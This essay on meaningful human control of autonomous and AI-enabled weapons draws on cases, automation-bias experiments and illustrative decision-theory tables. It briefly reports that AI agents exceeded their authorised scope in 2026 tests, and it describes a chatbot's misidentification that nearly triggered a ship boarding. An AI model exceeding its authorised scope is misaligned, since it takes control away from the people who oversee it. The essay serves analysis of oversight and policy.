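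Critics doubt that ordinary weapons meet this standard. A gunner who shells map coordinates may never think about the people there, and a soldier who sees his victim may kill him out of hatred, which seems no more dignified. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, argued in 2019 that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, partly because the word has so many meanings.

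Machines may turn out to be more accurate than soldiers. If they would kill 80 civilians where soldiers would kill 100, anyone who gives dignity absolute priority has to accept 20 more deaths to keep the decision in human hands, though someone who treats dignity as one reason among several does not.

Defenders can answer that the gunner's commander could at least have considered the people at those coordinates, but an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds barely considers the victim. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the philosopher Linda Eggert, who counts dignity, legal compliance and responsibility as problems for the popular idea of "meaningful human control". Having a person in the loop may not solve any of these problems.

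### Machine errors and who catches them

The argument from reliability depends on two assumptions, that machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee and that people can catch some of these failures because they have information the machine lacks. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support the first assumption better than the second. In March, a battery in Kuwait classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal did not protect it, and the crew fired. In April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer who did not intend to fire ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

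Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid erred first, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to automatic settings made the error worse. Advocates of delegation can say that engineers have had more than twenty years to fix such faults, but new software brings new ones. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several tests in 2026.

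In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran, because a false intelligence report said it carried parts for nuclear weapons. One source said the incident "almost started a war". According to CNN's account, as given in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air by the time officials looked closely at the report and found the error.

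CNN based its account on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not respond to the network's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was commercial. If the account is right, a human check prevented a confrontation between nuclear powers. There was time for that check because boarding a ship takes hours to prepare. An automatic missile battery that received the same false report might have left no time for one.

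### When a person in the loop adds little

The same case also complicates the argument for human control, because people were in the loop throughout. An analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and officers who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence. Keating uses the incident to argue that human oversight does not remove the risks of military AI, and that the larger danger may be how people behave when they work with it. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. AI makes it easier to feel confident in intelligence while obscuring where the data came from.

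*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful. Experiments could help determine how often this happens.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Reliance on AI seems to rise with a little knowledge and then fall as knowledge grows. Because changing an answer was sometimes correct, these figures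 measure reliance rather than error.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier experiment. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted and the rates are adjusted for differences between the groups, they are about 8% and 18%.

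Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in 44.4% of rounds for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the number of rounds suggests that they include cases in which the AI agreed with the first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer. They also could not test whether people miss a threat when the software raises no alert.

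In a simulated drone war described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of the images had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but when it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. When the robot disagreed, the accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

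In the West Point rounds reported here, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. This may explain much of the gap, although the groups and tasks also differed in other ways. Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to make people uncertain, not to copy how armed forces identify targets. Their study is best read as a warning about officers who cannot check the software's output.

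Advice from people can be just as influential. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the same advisers then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. The sample is small, but the results suggest that replacing the software with a human adviser would not by itself make an officer more independent.

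*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did tasks that matched their real jobs, perhaps because they had a reason to review the AI's advice properly. A targeting officer also has that reason but may not have time for a proper review.

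People can also overrule a machine that is right. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 while exchanging fire with Iranian boats. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. The US military's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system correctly recorded the plane's climb and its civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a military code. Advocates of delegating such decisions to machines can fairly count the deaths against human judgement. But the crew had labelled the aircraft as hostile, and an automatic firing mode that relied on that label might have made the same mistake.

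### What makes control real

Whether a human check reduces mistakes depends on how often the software is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors the person catches (*c*), and what share of its correct recommendations the person wrongly rejects (*r*). The rate of mistakes is *e* without the check and *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r* with it. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 recommended strikes, using invented numbers.

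| Situation | *e* | *c* | *r* | Mistakes without a check | Mistakes with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested officer, poor software | 10% | 50% | 2% | 100 | 68 |
| Exhausted officer, poor software | 10% | 10% | 2% | 100 | 108 |
| Rested officer, good software | 2% | 50% | 2% | 20 | 30 |

The officer can be worth keeping even though the last row seems to favour removing her, because the mistakes are of different kinds. She cuts wrongful strikes from 20 to ten but also spares about 20 lawful targets. If a missed target counts as one point of harm and a wrongful strike as ten, she reduces the total from 200 points to about 120. In missile defence, a missed target can sink the ship, so the same calculation could favour the software.

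To catch many errors, an officer needs time, information, training and the authority to refuse. An armed force can give her more time by slowing the flow of targets or adding officers, but this helps only if she can consult something other than the software's own conclusion. In the Chinese ship case, the standard format hid the fact that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A label on every AI-generated claim, with a link to the original intelligence, would have given readers a reason to check it sooner. Officials who know the US government's systems say there is no single standard for checking AI output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. After the strike on the school in Minab, which Keating says was probably due to outdated data, Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This may catch old data, but it still relies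 on the software to check itself.

Training should teach officers when a particular system fails. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain this difference but can't prove it, because the cadets also came from different backgrounds and already knew more about AI.

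The rules commanders set can matter more than the skill of the officer who approves a target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say Israeli officers had only seconds to approve Lavender's recommendations. They think the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. An officer who checks carefully against a lax standard will still approve many wrong targets.

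*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes "meaningful human command" as a replacement for "meaningful human control", which it defines as direct oversight of a system and the ability to intervene. This would suit forces that expect to lose their communications links, because a commander can give orders to units she cannot see. She would still need time to study the area, reliable information about it and training in how the weapon fails. But she can no longer refuse an attack once the weapon is out of contact.

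Authority to refuse depends partly on what happens to people who use it. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm. An officer will probably approve more targets than she should if she has to prove the software wrong before rejecting one, or if her refusals count against her promotion.

An armed force could test whether its officers are really in control by planting false targets among the real ones and automatically cancelling any strike on them. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If one target in 100 were false, an officer who approved 180 targets an hour would face about 14 false ones in an eight-hour shift. If she caught only two, the software would be making most of the decisions, even though she had authorized every strike.

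## Weighing the choice when the future is unknown

Planting false targets can show how well officers check the software today, but not what a government should permit in 2035, because the value of a human check depends on which future occurs.

Under controlled hybrid competition, few attacks come too fast for an officer to judge, and a mistaken shot could start the war both sides are trying to avoid. In a hype-driven race, a government that lets machines decide when to fire risks accidents and alarms its rival for no military gain. Under total algorithmic warfare, salvoes and jamming are routine, so speed, jamming and numbers become stronger reasons to let machines decide. The risk of starting a war by mistake matters less because the war has already begun, though a mistake could still widen it. The arguments from law and dignity change least, since a civilian has the same claim not to be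 wrongly killed in all three futures.

### Three policies in three futures

Under policy A, an officer approves every strike. Under B, software may fire by itself, but only at incoming weapons close to the ship, base or unit it defends. Under C, machines may choose and attack targets generally. The values below are illustrative, and higher is better. The number in brackets is the regret, or how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that future.

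| Policy | Controlled hybrid competition | Hype-driven race | Total algorithmic warfare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: human approval of every strike | 10 (0) | 8 (0) | 1 (6) | 6 |
| B: autonomy for local defence only | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 5 (2) | 2 |
| C: full delegation | 3 (7) | 0 (8) | 7 (0) | 8 |

A is best in the first two futures and C in the third, so a government that doesn't know which is coming needs a rule for choosing.

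### Expected value and minimax regret

The standard rule is to multiply an option's value in each future by the probability of that future, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total, or expected value. This follows the approach in Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, where the best act depends on what a person values and how likely she thinks each state of the world is.

We leave out the hype-driven race for now and call the probability of controlled hybrid competition *p*. A is then worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. B is worth 5 + 3*p*, and C is worth 7 − 4*p*. A is best when *p* is above 2/3, C when it is below 2/7, and B in between. Two advisers who put *p* at 30% and 65% disagree widely about the future but should both recommend B.

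Expected value works best when the probabilities come from data and the choice recurs. For example, a navy that has tested its interceptors against a missile hundreds of times can use the results to decide how many to fire each time, but nobody has comparable data for *p*.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. It selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is policy B, with a maximum regret of 2. The rule suits a government whose advisers agree on a short list of futures and on roughly how each policy would do in them, but not on how likely each future is.

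Its main weakness is that a far-fetched future counts as much as a likely one. The result can also depend on a policy that nobody would choose. Suppose a general proposes D, an all-out automated first-strike force worth 0, 0 and 14 in the three futures. D raises the best possible score in total algorithmic warfare to 14, so B's largest regret rises to 9, while C's stays at 8. D's largest regret is 10, so the rule rejects D but now picks C instead of B, although neither B nor C has changed. Planners outside defence have similar worries, and *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, discusses concerns about this kind of analysis.

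### Robust decision-making

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who ran its combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant for insight rather than prediction, and the sceptics wondered how useful such insight was.

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others later developed at RAND, is one answer. In the method described in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), planners agree on their goals, the available policies and what they don't know. They then use models to test each policy against thousands of combinations of assumptions, rather than to describe a best-estimate future. They look for what the failures have in common, amend the policy and test it again. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions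 Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) warns that seeking predictions can be dangerous when a problem is this complex.

Suppose the government wants at least 4 points in every future. A fails in total algorithmic warfare, C fails in the other two futures, and B passes. Planners would next vary the assumptions behind B's 5 points in war. They might find that B drops to 2 whenever the war depends on hunting mobile launchers far from any defended ship or base. They could then repair B, perhaps by letting a jammed weapon finish an attack on a launcher that an officer has picked, and watch for a signpost, such as a rival moving its missiles onto trucks.

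Ben-Haim applies a related method, which uses no probabilities, to deterrence and shows that uncertainty can reverse the apparent ranking of two options. In total algorithmic warfare, C looks better than B by 7 points to 5, but it relies on systems that nobody has tried against a great power. If one bad surprise lowered B's score by 1 point and C's by 4, B would still have the required 4 points, while C would have only 3.

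Critics doubt that such methods avoid probabilities, since somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test. They also ask why a government should settle for 4 points when it might get more. Because the methods are slow, they are of little use to a minister who must decide tonight, though they suit a 15-year procurement programme that ministers can revise as events unfold.

### When the choice changes the odds

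These calculations all assume that policy does not affect which future occurs. If *p* is fixed at 0.25, A is worth 3.25, B 5.75 and C 6.0, so C is the best choice. But suppose *p* is 0.5 under A or B, and delegation under C lowers it to 0.25. C is still worth 6.0, while A is now worth 5.5 and B 6.5, so B is the best choice. An adviser who recommends C because war is likely may be using a probability of war that holds only if C is chosen.

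The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this point about nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision*. Disarming could be better whether or not war comes and still be worse overall, if it made war more likely. Commonplaces and Comments (2011), a blog that discusses the passage, quotes the premise that would rule this out, that the probabilities are "the same, no matter which act is performed". That premise is false if weapons deter war, but a campaigner for disarmament can reply that weapons also make accidental war more likely. Full delegation raises the same dispute, since it might deter a rival from attacking or start a war that nobody ordered.

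In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Thomas Schelling considered the worst confrontation to be one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow. Shore batteries, by contrast, favour the defender so strongly that even an aggressor would rather be attacked. Local defences under B resemble shore batteries, so they should raise the risk of war less than C does, though they could still raise it somewhat. With the values in the table, B stays ahead of C's 6.0 as long as *p* under B is above 1/3.

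The threat of war can also push states to delegate, so only the change in the odds of war that delegation itself causes should count against C.

### Adding the cost of war

The scores make sense as ratings of how well each policy copes with a given future, but they leave out the harm of the war itself. C's higher score in total algorithmic warfare (7) than in controlled hybrid competition (3) therefore doesn't mean that a government that delegated would be better off at war. If the war did the same harm under every policy, say 100 points, including it would lower every score for that future equally and leave the regrets unchanged. With fixed odds, the ranking by expected value wouldn't change either.

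When the choice changes the odds, the harm from war matters a great deal. B's lead over C in the earlier example grows from 0.5 points to 25.5. Even if *p* would be 0.25 without delegation, C loses its earlier narrow lead over B once delegation lowers *p* by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

The same arithmetic can count against B. With *p* at 0.5 under B, A becomes better than B if human approval raises *p* to 0.51, and C does if fear of automatic retaliation raises it to 0.52. When war is this harmful, how well a policy works in a war matters much less than how it changes the chance of war. None of the wargames and simulations can measure that effect to within ten percentage points, let alone one.

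A catastrophe could also be more likely under one policy than another. Suppose there is no 100-point loss, but C brings a 1% chance in wartime of a software error that leads to nuclear war and a loss of 1,000 points. C's value in war falls from 7 to −3, and B is better than C in every future. But suppose human approval brings the same 1% chance, because slow defences let an attacker destroy much of the country's nuclear force and the country's leaders then fire the rest. A's value in war falls from 1 to −9, and A beats B only if *p* is above 7/8. Adding a catastrophe therefore favours the policy the analyst thinks is less likely to cause one.

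### How each side would dispute the table

A defender of A would say that 1 point is too low a score for it in war, because an officer can approve two interceptors at once and can check fixed targets days ahead. If A scores 3 in war instead, it beats B whenever *p* is above 1/2. The defender would also doubt that local defences would remain in place, because a battery on a drone or a ship can move up to a rival's coast and, as Tan points out, people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

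She might also argue for following a rule. Crooked Timber's *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) argues that people who know little and overrate their own abilities should follow a rule against preventive war rather than judge each case on its merits. The same reasoning could apply to delegation. A defender of C would answer that nobody knows the consequences of holding back either. *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* argues that, for war, the two cases only appear symmetrical. For delegation, the best reason to agree is that a government that holds back can still delegate next month, but it cannot undo the sinking of a ship that its battery hit by mistake. This reason is weaker if the government could lose the war within a week.

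A defender of C would say that 3 points in controlled hybrid competition is too low, because armed forces could set their machines to be cautious in peacetime. If C scores 6 there instead, it beats B whenever *p* is below 1/2. The same defender would probably also lower B's score in war, since shooting down missiles doesn't destroy their launchers.

If A gets 3 points in war and C gets 6 in controlled hybrid competition, B never has the highest expected value on its own. A is best when *p* is above 1/2, C is best when it is below, and all three policies tie at 6.5 points when it is exactly 1/2. B is still the best choice under minimax regret. The expected-value case for B therefore depends on A doing very badly in war and C doing very badly in controlled hybrid competition.

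### What rivals and small states would see

A rival responds to the policy it thinks a government has. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka makes the same point about threats, which deter only through what the other side believes. Suppose *p* is 0.5 if the rival is sure the government has chosen B, 0.25 if it is sure the government has chosen C, and falls between the two in proportion to its doubt about B. If the rival thinks "local defence only" is more than two-thirds likely to be a fiction, *p* falls below 1/3 and B is worth less than C.

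Official assurances may not reduce that doubt much. *AI's unbound sprint demands governance with purpose*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run Global Times, treats the Pentagon's AI strategy and its contracts with technology companies as proof that Washington wants dominance, and describes China's approach as responsible and centred on people. The piece is propaganda, but it shows which facts a rival can use to dismiss a promise of restraint. Limits on where batteries are deployed would be harder to dismiss because a rival can check them by satellite.

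A small state next to a great power barely affects the odds of a great-power war, so it can treat *p* as nearly fixed, and a value of 0.25 favours C. It may also be unable to recover from early losses. If its value for A in war is −5 because the enemy could occupy the whole country while officers were checking targets, A beats B only when *p* is above 5/6. But if ten small allies all follow this reasoning, the rival faces ten sets of automatic weapons, any of which could draw the great powers into a war, probably fought on the small states' territory. Small states therefore have good reason to want local defences for themselves and to oppose full delegation by their larger allies.

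### Building the weapons but withholding permission

Governments can also combine these policies, for example by building machines capable of full delegation but keeping human approval unless war is coming. Suppose *p* is 0.5, and let *w* be the chance of getting a warning in time to switch to C. Leaving out losses from the war itself, starting from A is worth 5.5 + 3*w* and starting from B is worth 6.5 + *w*. A is the better starting point if a timely warning is more likely than not. B is better against a surprise attack, which favours having local defences switched on already.

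The United States is close to this position. Its targeting doctrine foresees fully autonomous systems, but a Pentagon official quoted by NDTV said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon could easily reverse that restraint by rewriting its own directive. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for limits in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. A statute would be harder to change, which would make the restraint more believable but could also delay a switch the country needed.

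Dividing the decision between institutions might help. *Self-Containment* (Adam and Sekeris, 2010) models a state that commits itself to peace by separating the decision to arm from the decision to fight. A legislature could control permission for full delegation while the defence ministry controlled purchases. However, the model is theoretical, and the separation is meant to prevent arming as well as fighting, so a government that has already built the weapons gets only part of the benefit.

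Dismantling the capability takes years, even though permission can be granted in minutes. The Autonomous Warfare Command would add to the difficulty, because once it has a headquarters, its career staff and suppliers will have reasons to argue for using what they have built.

### Authority given in advance

Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on what would trigger a response and "predelegate command authority" for cases when there is very little time to respond. She doesn't say the authority should go to machines. It could go to a NATO commander who would otherwise have to wait for member governments. This would let the alliance respond faster while keeping a person in charge. She separately calls for clear rules of engagement for autonomous and semi-autonomous response systems.

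She also advises NATO not to shift its red lines when an adversary calls an attack an accident or a loss of control. This discourages false excuses, but it is risky when combined with automatic responses. If the excuse is true, NATO may have retaliated before anyone can consider it.

The narrow cases could also be defined by how serious an attack is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that explicit human approval may matter more for severe or escalatory attacks than for every minor engagement. They warn that approving everything could become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". Their approach would save officers' attention for the decisions that most need it. But the rival also decides what counts as escalatory, so software could treat an attack as minor when it hits something the rival considers vital.

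A list of forbidden targets is easier to apply. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose steps for Washington and Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

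A government can cancel advance authority with one order, but only for weapons that can receive the order. Cancelling the authority may also be politically difficult. President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in emergencies, and Kennedy and Johnson kept such arrangements in place.

### Automatic return to human approval

The third option is to make permission expire, as with the island batteries' six-hour authority to fire. After six hours, an officer must again approve each shot unless a minister renews the authority. A clock inside the weapon can enforce this limit even when jamming has cut the communications link. A condition such as "until the attack is over" would be much less reliable, because the software would have to judge whether the attack had ended.

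Expiry ends a permission that ministers have forgotten to revoke, but they may still renew it routinely. A month of six-hour periods requires 120 renewals. If each renewal independently has a 99% chance of being granted, the chance that the permission lasts the month without a break is about 30%. At 99.9%, it is about 89%. A rival that learned the expiry time could also attack just afterwards, so permissions for different batteries would have to expire at different times.

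This is the easiest of the three arrangements to undo, because human approval returns unless somebody acts to prevent it. Undoing it still requires officers who can judge targets after weeks of leaving the work to software, and Kunertova warns that people risk losing skills as they hand more tasks to machines. An armed force could keep some batteries under human approval throughout the war so that some crews stay in practice.
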